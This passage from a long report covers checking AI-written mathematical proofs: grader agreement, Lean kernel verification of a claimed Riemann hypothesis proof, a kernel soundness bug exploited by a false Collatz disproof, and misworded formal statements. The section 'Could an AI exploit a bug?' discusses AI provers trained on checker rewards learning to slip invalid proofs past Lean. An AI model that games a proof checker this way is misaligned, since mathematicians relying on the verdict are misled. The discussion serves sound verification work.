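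In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The analysis is therefore good evidence against letting a weaker reviewer overrule a stronger machine, but much weaker evidence against letting the reviewer ask for a second look. The 2026 analysis also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although it can't show that dividing the work caused this.

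### AI graders and human graders

Human graders don't always agree about a proof, which limits how well any machine can match them. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and had two experts grade 48 of the solutions from 0 to 7. The experts gave the same grade to 58% of them and were within one point on 85%. In competitions where graders only pass or fail a proof, they agree about 90% of the time. In *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026), two human graders gave the same grade to only 32% of 65 undergraduate answers.

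Machines now come close to this standard, and sometimes reach it. None of the 20 models that Ospanov and colleagues tested agreed with the experts as closely as the experts agreed with each other. On the undergraduate proofs, however, the best AI graders matched the agreed human grades as well as, or slightly better than, the two human graders had matched each other. Some models pass too many proofs. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of a set of university-level proofs, of which human experts passed 67.7%.

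The largest of these tests, Grayzel's *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), had three inexpensive models judge 1,000 olympiad proofs by comparing each with a correct solution. Individually, the models agreed with the human pass/fail decision 80–87% of the time, though failing every proof would have produced 66% agreement. Requiring all three to pass a proof raised agreement to 88%, but human graders had failed about one in seven of the proofs that all three passed.

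If the human grades are correct, this strict panel caught about 93% of the wrong proofs and rejected about 22% of the right ones. Most of the proofs in the test were wrong, so most of the panel's objections were correct. Applied to 1,000 proofs of which 10 were wrong, the same panel would object to about 9 wrong proofs and 220 right ones, so only about 4% of its objections would be correct. It would catch more errors than the human reviewer in the table above, but would be even less suitable for overruling the prover.

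AI graders save people the most reading when most proofs are wrong. By Nie and colleagues' formula, the number of proofs a person has to read for each right one found, after an AI grader has filtered them, is

1 + w(1 − c) / ((1 − w)(1 − f))

Suppose 90% of proofs are wrong. Without a grader, a person would have to read 10 proofs for each right one. Now suppose a grader screens the proofs first and rejects 5% of the right ones by mistake. The person would read about 7 proofs for each right one if the grader catches 36% of the wrong proofs, as a simple AI vote did on First Proof solutions, and about 5 if it catches 58%, as OSVerify did. If only 1% of proofs are wrong, a person without a grader reads about 1.01 proofs for each right one, so a grader could save almost no reading. The remaining problem is to find the rare wrong proof among the right ones.

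### A hundred papers a day

Kontorovich says he would not rely on an AI system that wrote 100 research papers a day, even if 99 of them were entirely correct. He would have to read all 100 to find the wrong one, so he would spend his days confirming correct results and might still miss the error. He could not safely build on any theorem until he had checked it.

Reading AI solutions takes considerable effort. Howlett quotes Lauren Williams of the First Proof team calling the grading of an AI solution "kind of a painful, thankless task". First Proof's third round, released in October 2026, took this effort into account in its scoring. *From Solvers to Research* reports that a wrong solution could receive negative marks, while a blank one received zero.

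Kontorovich anticipates the objection that the published literature may already be less than 99% correct. He replies that readers can judge a human paper by signs such as how its author handles awkward cases, whereas 100 papers from the same AI system don't differ in such signs and all deserve equal suspicion. He also says raising the system's accuracy to 99.999% would not help, because readers can't tell which results are right if the error rate is above zero.

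If a mathematician builds on 50 papers that are each 99% likely to be right, and their errors are independent, the chance that all 50 are right is only about 61%. If each paper is 99.999% likely to be right, that chance rises to about 99.95%. At that level of reliability, a system that wrote 100 papers a day would produce a wrong one about every 1,000 days. Most mathematicians already accept greater risks when they cite papers they haven't checked.

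A better reply on Kontorovich's behalf is that someone has to establish the 99.999% figure. If checkers examine 300 randomly chosen papers and find no errors, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of the papers are wrong. To show in the same way that fewer than 1 in 100,000 are wrong, they would have to check about 300,000 papers, more than eight years of the system's output, without missing any errors.

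Better AI reviewers could reduce the problem without removing it. If one reviewer catches 90% of the wrong papers, the error rate among those that pass falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,000, and a second, independent reviewer would reduce it to about 1 in 10,000. But if the second reviewer misses the same errors as the first, the rate stays at about 1 in 1,000. People could still help by catching errors that all the AI reviewers miss, but they would have to read a great many correct papers to find an error.

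Kontorovich's own solution is formal proof. He would happily use a system that wrote only 10 papers a year if each came with a formally verified proof and he could read the formal statements well enough to confirm their meaning. When he wrote this in September 2025, it seemed natural to give up quantity for certainty, but mathematicians may not have to now that AI can write both papers and formal proofs.

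## What computer-checked proof takes over from people

Kontorovich proposes that mathematicians rely on formal proofs, which means trusting a program instead of a referee. The argument for doing so is also the strongest argument that the need for people to check proofs was always temporary.

1. A formal proof is correct if every step follows one of a fixed list of rules.
2. A program can test each step against the rules without understanding the mathematics.
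3. AI can turn an informal proof into a formal one, or write the formal proof directly.
4. So nobody has to read a proof to find out whether it is correct.

The first two premises are decades old. The third became realistic only in 2026 and doesn't yet hold for every paper.

A working proof checker rejects a formal proof only when some step breaks the rules, whereas a human reviewer may also reject a valid proof. The checker's result can therefore be final, however good the prover becomes.

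### From source code to verdict

In Lean, a proof is a piece of data, and the statement it proves is the data's type. A proof of "if P then Q" is a function that turns a proof of P into a proof of Q. Giving it a proof of something else is a type error, like entering a name in a date field. In the Lean proof that m + n is even when m = 2a and n = 2b, the last line supplies the number a + b and a proof that m + n = 2(a + b). Supplying ab instead would require a proof that m + n = 2ab. No such proof exists, because a = 1 and b = 2 give m + n = 6 but 2ab = 4. The kernel checks types this way throughout the proof.

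Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London who writes the blog Xena, poses four questions about any Lean proof, especially one written by AI. Does the statement in Lean mean the same as the theorem in ordinary mathematical language? Does Lean compile the code without errors? Is the theorem proved there exactly that statement, and not a similar one? And is the proof valid? No checker can settle the first question, because it is about meaning. For the other three, the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes increasingly strict checks.

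1. Compile the source code. The source consists largely of instructions, such as `omega`. Lean carries them out, builds the detailed proof and passes it to the kernel. This catches honest mistakes.
2. List the axioms. An author can fill a gap with the word `sorry`, which Lean treats as an assumption. A command prints every assumption behind a theorem, and only Lean's three standard axioms should appear.
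3. Replay the compiled files. A separate program sends the stored proofs through the kernel again, in case some code added a theorem without having the kernel check it.
4. Export the proof. Compiling a project runs whatever code its author wrote, which could tamper with the computer doing the checking. People therefore compile a suspect project in a sandbox, an isolated part of the machine, and write out the finished proof as plain data with nothing in it to run.
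5. Run other kernels on the export. If different people wrote them in different programming languages, a fault in one is less likely to be in the rest.
6. Compare the statements. Someone writes the theorem, without a proof, in a separate file that they trust. A tool called Comparator confirms that the project proves exactly that theorem. Without this check, a project could define "the Riemann hypothesis" as 1 = 1 and prove it.

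Comparator can handle the last three steps together. Mathematicians working on their own proofs rarely need checks this strict, but the manual recommends Comparator for any proof that may be malicious, including unreviewed AI proofs.

According to the Lean Language Reference, even after all six steps people must still trust that Lean's logic is consistent, the sandbox is secure, Comparator itself is correct, no single fault affects every kernel at once, and the trusted file is worded correctly.

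### The Riemann hypothesis proof

Referees could hardly have checked the proof that Levent Alpöge released on 20 November. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), it consisted of 175,187 files with no comments to guide a reader, and Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument himself. Reading its 17 million lines at a rate of one every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would take about 16 years.

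Buzzard had published his four questions eight days earlier, and the Lean and Mathlib communities used them to organize the verification. They could answer the first one quickly because Alpöge had used Mathlib's existing statement of the hypothesis, which experts had reviewed. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran many of the other checks using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The results below are from his *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

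| Check | Finished on 20 November (UTC) | What it established |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling all 175,187 files | 16:43 | The code builds without errors |
| Listing the axioms | Time not given | The theorem uses only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Comparing the Mathlib files with the official copies | Time not given | Nobody had altered the library's definitions |
| Replaying every file through Lean's kernel | About 18:17 | No theorem had bypassed the kernel |
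| Running nanoda, a separately written kernel, on the export | 19:05 | A second program accepts the whole proof |
| Running con-leche, a kernel with its own correctness proof, on the export | 21:19 | A third program accepts it |
| Comparing the statements with con-leche | 21:19 | The project proves Mathlib's version of the hypothesis |
| Running lean4lean, another kernel, on every file | About 21:55 | A fourth program accepts it |

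Once the export existed, con-leche checked it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds. Five files exceeded lean4lean's default limit on computation but passed when Sutherland raised it. The copy of con-leche that came with Lean gave no verdict because it didn't support one kind of definition used in the proof, so Sutherland used a newer version.

Dozens of other people compiled the code and obtained the same export. The communities wrote a short file that stated the hypothesis and imported only Mathlib, and Comparator confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks on the university's machines and finished on 21 November. The communities certified the proof that day.

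One check may still have been unfinished. The communities listed Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof, but Maier wrote that the kernel's run on the full export had produced no result by the following morning. This left little unchecked, since the same kernel had already accepted every file separately and several other kernels had accepted the export.

A complete run became easier on 25 November, when Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that, a day later, six kernels had accepted it and Comparator had confirmed that its theorems were the same as the original's. Rubinstein's computers didn't allow the sandbox, but Sutherland's sandboxed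 runs gave the same result.

People provided the computers, chose the checks, dealt with failed runs and compared results, all of which they could do without following the argument. Sutherland and Rubinstein both used Anthropic's agent to check a proof from Anthropic, but the agent only ran the checking programs, and both published what others need to repeat the checks. Using Anthropic's agent would have been a serious weakness if they had asked for its opinion of the proof. Following Sutherland's instructions takes about 100 gigabytes of memory, more than a laptop has, but many mathematics departments could provide it.

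### Fermat, the finite simple groups and Kepler

Mathematicians had accepted the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for three decades before Anthropic formalized it. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard says he was already 99.9% sure of it and that most number theorists were 100% sure. He learned "essentially nothing" mathematically from the formalization. But he was impressed that AI had translated thousands of pages of the literature in 11 days, when he had a £1 million grant to spend five years on a less complete formalization. His grant also covers work that Anthropic didn't do, including additions to Mathlib and a guide to the modern proof.

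Buzzard first tried to test the code on his own computer, which ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Even there, compiling took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Mathlib, but Comparator then confirmed the result. Ideally, a company wouldn't provide the computer used to test its own work, but others could repeat the check elsewhere.

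The main argument in Anthropic's code covers only prime exponents of 17 and above. An earlier formalization covers the smaller odd primes, which completes the proof. A referee might not notice if a long proof left out the exponent 13, but Lean can't accept the general theorem until every case has a proof.

A formal proof doesn't necessarily certify the papers it draws on. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, used AI agents to compare parts of the code with their sources. Some intermediate results covered only the special case the proof needed, and others used different definitions from the sources. None of the differences he investigated showed an error in the papers or the code. But if the Lean code proves only a special case of a paper's theorem, the rest of the theorem remains unchecked.

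The classification of finite simple groups says that each of these groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, belongs to one of a few infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. About a hundred mathematicians wrote the original proof over several decades, in thousands of journal pages. The company Axiom has now formalized it in 43.1 million lines, citing 715 papers and books. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, report a problem in a published argument for one component, the Unbalanced Group Theorem. They used a different route, so the classification still holds. The case doesn't show how common such problems are, because formalizers need only one valid route and can pass over faulty arguments they don't use.

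Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture shows why human referees struggle with very large proofs. He submitted about 300 pages and a large amount of code and data to the *Annals of Mathematics*. In 2003, after several years, the editor told him that the referees had run out of energy and would never be able to certify the proof, but the journal published it anyway. Hales and his colleagues finished a formal proof in 2014, using the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle.

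The referees were experts in the subject, and their 99 percent confidence turned out to be justified, but they lacked the stamina to check everything, a limit that programs don't have. Formalizing the proof, however, took so much work that in 2014 it was not a practical replacement for refereeing. AI has since removed most of that labour. This is the strongest argument for calling the referee's line-by-line check transitional.

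### When the checker is wrong

Lean's kernel accepted a false proof in July 2026. On the 25th, Ramana Kumar published what looked like a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. According to the conjecture, if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, and multiplying it by 3 and adding 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. From 6, the sequence is 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

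Kumar's proof exploited a soundness bug. The kernel failed to check one part of certain unusual definitions, which made it possible to prove a contradiction. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so the same trick could have "proved" the conjecture just as easily. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warned that the bug could be exploited even when people used Comparator.

Kiran Gopinathan isolated the bug and reported it on 28 July. The developers had a fix an hour later, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). The bug was a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic. Writing ordinary mathematics could not have triggered it, because it required sending a specially constructed definition straight to the kernel.

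More worryingly, the false proof had also passed an older version of nanoda. Nanoda didn't have Lean's bug, but that version had an unrelated one, and the proof exploited both. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before the report about Lean, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof.

Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of Isabelle, used the episode to question whether independent checkers are worth the trouble. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. De Moura supplied counterexamples two days later. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to look for further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught every one he found. These examples show that a second checker can catch what the first one misses, but they came from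 a deliberate search, so nobody yet has an example of nanoda stopping a false theorem that someone believed.

Paulson mainly recommends making kernels smaller. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for complicated recursive definitions, whereas Isabelle constructs them outside the kernel from a few basic principles, and a mistake there can't cause a false theorem to be accepted. His criticism is persuasive, because the July bug was in exactly this part of Lean. The developers are now simplifying the kernel but are not adopting Isabelle's design.

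### Could an AI exploit a bug?

Developers often train AI systems by rewarding them for proofs that Lean accepts. A system might then learn to get invalid proofs past Lean if that is easier than proving the theorem. De Moura, in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, says such systems "will exploit every shortcut". Breitner, who works on Lean's checkers, considers the danger theoretical so far. He has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. This is reassuring but limited evidence, since a successful exploit might go unnoticed.

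Using several checkers gives less protection against deliberate exploits than against accidents. If two kernels make independent mistakes, they will rarely both accept the same faulty proof. But a system that has found a weakness in each kernel can write a faulty proof that both accept every time, as happened with the false Collatz proof. A second kernel therefore helps against exploits only if it is hard to find weaknesses in both.

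People also tend to notice errors sooner when the theorem is important. A disproof of a famous conjecture attracted immediate attention, and Gopinathan found the fault within three days, but a false lemma among hundreds of minor results might go unnoticed. So it makes sense to run several kernels routinely, even on unsurprising results, and recent versions of Lean can do this with a single command.

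### Checkers with their own proofs

A more ambitious answer is to prove that the checker itself works. Con-leche, which Claude wrote under Breitner's supervision, was the first Lean kernel with such a proof. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, explains that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, all of them can be interpreted as true statements about sets. A contradiction can't be true under any interpretation, so con-leche can't accept one. This rules out the kind of programming mistake behind the false Collatz proof, as well as inconsistencies in the logic that con-leche implements.

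The proof still depends on some assumptions, including the consistency of set theory. Gödel showed that a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency, so the proof has to rest on an assumption from outside Lean. Few mathematicians will object, since most already rely on set theory.

Another difficulty is that Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is correct, which looks circular. If that kernel is faulty, its approval might be worthless. But the kernel would wrongly accept the proof only if the proof contained an error that triggered a fault in the kernel, either by accident or because someone planted it. The July bug required an unusual construction, so such an accident is unlikely.

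A correct program can also go wrong if the compiler, the software that turns it into machine instructions, has a bug. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking method. Con-leche and con-ron depend on different compilers, which are unlikely to share a bug. Using both gives good protection against a compiler error, but not against a mistake in the set theory behind the two programs.

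The size of AI-generated proofs may become the harder problem. The exported proof of the Riemann hypothesis is about 62 gigabytes. At the same ratio, a billion lines of Lean would need about 3.6 terabytes, and de Moura says people are already proposing libraries of that size. He admits that exporting and rechecking a whole project will not work at that scale, and his team is working on ways to check only what has changed. Until these exist, only people with very powerful computers may be able to check the largest projects independently. But Sernau's short version of the Riemann proof suggests much of the code is unnecessary.

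### Papers with no formal proof

None of these checks helps with a paper that has no formal proof. Most of the existing literature and more than half of OpenAI's October results have none, so a person has to check them until someone formalizes them.

Some papers with Lean code also need a human check. Buzzard counted about 38 of OpenAI's 290 theorems with accompanying code where the code doesn't state the paper's main result, though OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did. In November he noted that nobody had systematically run his tests on many of the others, although he had no reason to expect them to fail.

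Formalizing an ordinary research paper is becoming much easier. In February 2026, Jaume de Dios Pont suggested to Mitchell Taylor that language models could now do it, and within a month the two had their models' formalizations of two joint papers in Lean. More than a dozen people in their research community have since done the same. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) says that about ten hours of classes taught him enough to check that AI had formalized his papers correctly. Others may find this harder, because Taylor was checking his own papers and his colleagues had built a Lean library for part of their subject. Authors in other fields may have to formalize a great deal of background first.

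Taylor also uses Lean before a paper is finished. A paper of over 100 pages on differential equations may have five or six largely separate parts, and one mistake can spoil the whole argument. He formalizes each part as he goes, which lets him take more risks with the next. Lean does some of the checking that a careful co-author used to do, well before a referee sees the paper.

### Who still has to check

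When several up-to-date kernels accept a complete formal proof of a theorem, referees no longer need to read the proof to decide whether it is valid. For these theorems, that part of the referee's role was transitional and has largely ended. Referees can instead spend their time judging whether the formal statement is the right one and whether the result is interesting. If there is no formal proof, they still have to read the argument, unless the editor asks the author to formalize it first.

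A much smaller group now has to check the proof-checking software. It includes Breitner and de Moura, who understand the kernels, and volunteers such as Sutherland and Rubinstein, who run them on important proofs. Their mistakes could affect thousands of theorems at once, whereas a referee's mistake usually affects one paper and those that rely on it. AI already does much of this work. It wrote con-leche's correctness proof and found bugs in Lean's kernel, so even this group's technical work may be transitional.

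Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, doesn't think a Lean certificate can replace his own judgement. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), he says he believes results verified in Lean but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". In his view, he doesn't know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. By that standard, mathematicians don't know most of the theorems they cite, since they usually rely on authors and referees. A Lean certificate is a better authority than a referee's report in one respect, because a sceptic can recheck the proof with a different program. But even if the checker were perfect, Friedman would still have to study the proof to understand why the theorem is true.

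## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

*Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* explains to students that the kernel guarantees only that the supplied proof establishes the supplied statement. Even when several kernels accept a proof, this does not show that the formal statement is the one mathematicians had in mind, which is the first of Buzzard's four questions. That depends on the translation into Lean, which AI now often does.

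### A valid proof of the wrong theorem

The lecture uses the claim that every prime greater than 2 is odd. If a translator reverses the inequality by mistake, the Lean version is about primes less than 2. There are none, so the statement is vacuously true, and Lean would also accept a proof that all of them are even. If the translator instead adds a condition that the prime is less than 100, the theorem is still true, but it covers 24 primes instead of infinitely many. In both cases the proof is valid and every kernel will accept it.

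Buzzard's example on Xena is Fermat's Last Theorem, written as the claim that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. The claim is false, though it looks right, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Requiring a, b and c to be at least 1 fixes it.

The false version compiles because the code only attaches a name to a statement. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that users can therefore confuse a statement with its proof. No proof of the false version could compile, but a disproof could, and a program told to settle the question would find one at once. Everyone would blame the wording, since mathematicians have had a proof of the real theorem for three decades. With an open conjecture, they might take longer to suspect the wording.

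A wrong version is harder to notice when it happens to be true. Suppose the Lean file covered only exponents that are multiples of 4. Fermat proved the case n = 4, and the other multiples follow from it because, for example, a⁸ + b⁸ = c⁸ is the same as (a²)⁴ + (b²)⁴ = (c²)⁴. A system could then correctly prove a seventeenth-century result under the name of Fermat's Last Theorem. Loeffler and Stoll warned in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) that AI might do this with an open conjecture, and that mathematicians might believe the conjecture itself was settled.

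The risk of formalizing the wrong question is easy to underestimate. *LeanMarathon* (2026), which describes a system for translating research papers into Lean, presents a complete Lean proof as the remedy for the low share of correct answers in Google DeepMind's Erdős trial. Lean would have rejected the flawed proofs, but 50 of the other 63 answers misread the question. If the formal statements had contained the same misreadings, Lean would have accepted those proofs.

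### The Riemann hypothesis, clause by clause

Mathlib's two-line statement of the Riemann hypothesis is that every complex number s meeting three conditions has real part 1/2. Changing any part of it could produce a different theorem.

| Part of the statement | In Lean | What a change would do |
|---|---|---|
| For every complex number s | `∀ (s : ℂ)` | If s had to be a real number, the statement would be much easier to prove, because the only real zeros are −2, −4, −6 and so on, which a later clause excludes |
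| if ζ(s) = 0 | `riemannZeta s = 0` | Without this, s = 2 would be a counterexample |
| and s is not −2, −4, −6, … | `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | Without this, s = −2 would be a counterexample, because ζ(−2) = 0 |
| and s is not 1 | `s ≠ 1` | Removing this turns out to change nothing |
| then the real part of s is 1/2 | `s.re = 1 / 2` | With `s.re < 1` instead, the statement would follow from a theorem of 1896 that Mathlib already contains |

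The statement's meaning also depends on small details. Because Lean's natural numbers start at 0, the formula −2(n + 1) starts at −2, as it should. In the last clause, 1/2 means one half because the real part of s is a real number. If Lean treated 1 and 2 as natural numbers, it would round 1/2 down to 0, and the statement would put the zeros on the wrong line.

The clause about s = 1 concerns a point where the zeta function has no value, since it grows without limit as s approaches 1. A function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so the usual practice is to assign an arbitrary "junk value" at such points. Loeffler and Stoll's value at 1 results from their construction rather than a direct choice. One step subtracts 1/(1 − s), which at s = 1 is 1/0. Lean defines 1/0 as 0, and the later steps turn that into some value for ζ(1).

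When Loeffler first announced the formal statement, it didn't exclude s = 1. Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out that if the junk value there happened to be 0, 1 would count as a zero with real part 1, and the formal hypothesis would be false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. After a long calculation, Loeffler and Stoll found that the value is (γ − log 4π)/2, where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. This is about −0.98, so the first version had been correct by luck.

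The statement also depends on what `riemannZeta` means, which the two lines don't show. A reader can check this without going through the thousands of lines behind it. Only one function is differentiable everywhere except at 1 and equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … whenever the real part of s is greater than 1. Mathlib contains proofs that `riemannZeta` has both properties, so its definition can't be wrong anywhere except at 1.

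Alpöge's release also proves the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a similar claim about related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines the release's own statements about these functions. Two of those statements require the real part of s to be strictly greater than 0, and both would be false if "greater than" were changed to "at least". For example, one of the simplest L-functions, (1 − 2⁻ˢ)ζ(s), is zero at s = 2πi/log 2 (about 9.06i), where 2⁻ˢ equals 1 and the real part of s is 0.

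In all, a reader has to check 19 lines of statements for a proof that originally ran to 17 million lines. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's part, and Rubinstein published an explanation of why the release's five theorems amount to the ordinary and generalized hypotheses.

A formal statement can change meaning without changing wording if the definitions it relies on change. The original release and the shortened proof use different versions of Mathlib. According to Artificial Wasteland, Sutherland found that the top-level definitions agreed but some lower ones didn't, and he said he had not formally checked that the two versions were equivalent. A difference that matters is unlikely in such a closely watched part of the library, but someone reading only the 19 lines would not see one.

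### How much there is to read

The Riemann hypothesis is easy to state in Lean because Mathlib already has the zeta function. According to Xena, Mathlib doesn't yet have some of the definitions needed to state the Hodge conjecture, and a proposed formal statement uses over 10,000 lines of additional code just to say what the unproved conjecture is.

The classification of finite simple groups has a similar problem. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) gives the list the theorem has to reproduce: the cyclic groups of prime order, the alternating groups on at least five symbols, sixteen families of groups of Lie type, and the 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. The file with the formal statement imports over 250,000 lines of an AI-generated library. Buzzard estimates that about 5,600 of them contain the definitions that matter. Reading those at one line a minute would take about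 93 hours, and the reader would need to know both Lean and the sporadic groups well. As of November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the library's definitions of the sporadic groups.

Some mismatches are obvious. In about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, believes the code for a paper on the homotopy hypothesis has the same problem. Some pairs that do correspond still differ in ways that are harder to see. Ten days after the release, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) wrote in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that many of the informal and formal versions diverge "in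 subtle or significant ways".

The same caution applies to OpenAI's papers of 4 December on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. They describe spaces that have the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof that one such space exists. That is enough to disprove the conjecture, but the papers also claim that infinitely many exist, which the Lean theorem doesn't cover.

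### Mis-stated Erdős problems

The best evidence on how formal statements go wrong comes from *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a collection of 7,559 statements in Lean, 1,642 of them open research problems. Its maintainers have corrected 291 misstated entries. In 252 of these (87%), the source was clear and the translator made the mistake. In 23, the source left out a condition that specialists take for granted, and in 16 the source was wrong or had been repeated inaccurately.

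A typical translation error involved polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as x² + x + 1. In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of x, and in this example the coefficients of x³, x⁴ and so on are 0, which is even. No polynomial met the definition, so any claim about all such polynomials was true.

AI solved Erdős Problem 918 only in a mis-stated form. The problem concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. A graph's chromatic number is the smallest number of colours needed to give every two joined points different colours. The symbols ℵ₀, ℵ₁ and ℵ₂ are the three smallest infinite sizes. Erdős and András Hajnal asked whether a graph with ℵ₂ points can need ℵ₂ colours when every part of it with ℵ₁ points needs at most ℵ₀. A draft statement in Lean required each of those parts to need exactly ℵ₀ colours, and AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's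 theorem prover, found a trivial solution to that version.

With "exactly", a short argument shows that no such graph exists.

1. Take any part with ℵ₁ points and colour it with ℵ₀ colours.
2. There are too many points to share out thinly, so some colour must go to ℵ₁ of them.
3. No two points of that colour are joined, so by themselves they need only one colour, not ℵ₀.

With "at most", one colour is allowed, and the argument fails.

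The draft's author could have found the wrong wording in Erdős's own work. His 1968 paper with Hajnal includes "at most", but a paper he published in 1969 omits it, so checking the draft against the later paper would not have revealed the error.

*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes how the AI system Aristotle, working from an informal argument by GPT-5.2 Pro, produced a Lean proof of one version of a vaguely worded problem. It was unclear whether Erdős had meant this version, and he could not be asked because he died in 1996. Mathematicians now regard the problem as fully solved. It was the first on the Erdős list that they recognized as solved by AI autonomously, with no earlier proof in the literature.

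Some misstatements are harmless. The Lean version of Problem 124 included an unintended assumption, but Aristotle's proof never used it, so the proof also worked without it.

### Must a person confirm the match?

These cases support an argument that people will always have a part in accepting mathematics, even if machines never make a logical mistake.

1. A proof settles a question only if it answers what people asked.
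2. What they asked depends on what they meant.
3. So a person must confirm that the formal statement matches.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute. Premise 2 is right for most questions, but what people meant isn't always settled in advance. Several attempts to formalize Erdős Problem 978 showed that its wording needed extra conditions, which the published problem now includes, so formalizing the question changed it. And if an AI system poses a question, there is no human intention to match until somebody wants to use the answer.

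People's intentions set the standard for a formal statement, but that doesn't show that people must check the statement against those intentions. Similarly, a customer decides what to order, but a warehouse worker can check the parcel against the order without calling the customer. Machines can already do some of the checking for formal statements in several ways.

AI tools can compare the formal statement with the source. The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* use Gemini and other tools to do this, though people still review every contribution. A careful enough machine could in principle catch the 87% of errors that arose in translation. For the other 13%, it would need information that isn't in the text, but most of that is public. For example, one of Ben Green's open problems is implicitly about sufficiently large numbers. A specialist knows this from reading similar problems, and a model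 trained on such problems could infer it. Some subjects also leave less room for error. *OEIS Open* (2026) considers the risk relatively low for conjectures about integer sequences, because they mostly involve whole numbers and simple operations instead of long chains of definitions.

Machines can also test a definition by proving consequences that ought to hold. More than a third of the entries in *Formal Conjectures* are tests or basic facts about definitions. A test that x² + x + 1 has only odd coefficients would have exposed the faulty definition immediately. The maintainers also run provers on the whole collection, looking for both proofs and disproofs, and these runs mostly reveal misstatements.

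These methods still miss many mismatches. After releasing a fixed set of 100 statements, the maintainers audited it and found at least 14 that didn't match their sources. Seven were slightly different problems at least as hard as the originals, four were impossible to prove as stated, and three were weaker than intended. Only the three weaker statements could lead someone to think that a system had proved more than it had. The set consisted of known results and supporting statements, so the rate for open problems may differ.

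Finally, a successful proof is evidence that the formal statement says what was meant. Buzzard calls Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that its statement of the classification is right. If the definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, accidentally described something else, the real Monster would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and no valid proof could exist. With so many intricate definitions, accidental mistakes would probably have made the theorem impossible to prove.

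This works only for mistakes that make the theorem false. If an entry on the list were too broad, the theorem would still be true and might be easier to prove. It would be trivial if the entry admitted every finite simple group. Separate facts about the groups can help rule out such an entry. Höhn (2026), in *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, constructed 15 of the 26 sporadic groups and proved their sizes and simplicity. If someone proved that Axiom's definitions describe the same 15 groups, a reader would have much less to check.

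How strongly a proof suggests that its formal statement is too weak also depends on the prover. Suppose that 3 of 100 formal statements of open problems are so weak that any good prover can prove them, and the other 97 are as hard as intended. A prover that can settle 1% of the hard ones will produce about four proofs, three of them worthless. One that can settle half will produce about 51, still with only three worthless. So a surprising proof from a weak prover is a reason to reread the statement, as Problem 918 illustrates, but a weaker reason as provers improve.

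It helps to settle the formal statement before anyone has a proof, because nobody can then adjust the wording to suit the result. OpenAI's formal proof about the Navier–Stokes equations used a statement that was already in *Formal Conjectures*, with only technical changes. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and the complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere also have formal proofs of statements that were already there.

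### Who compares and who decides

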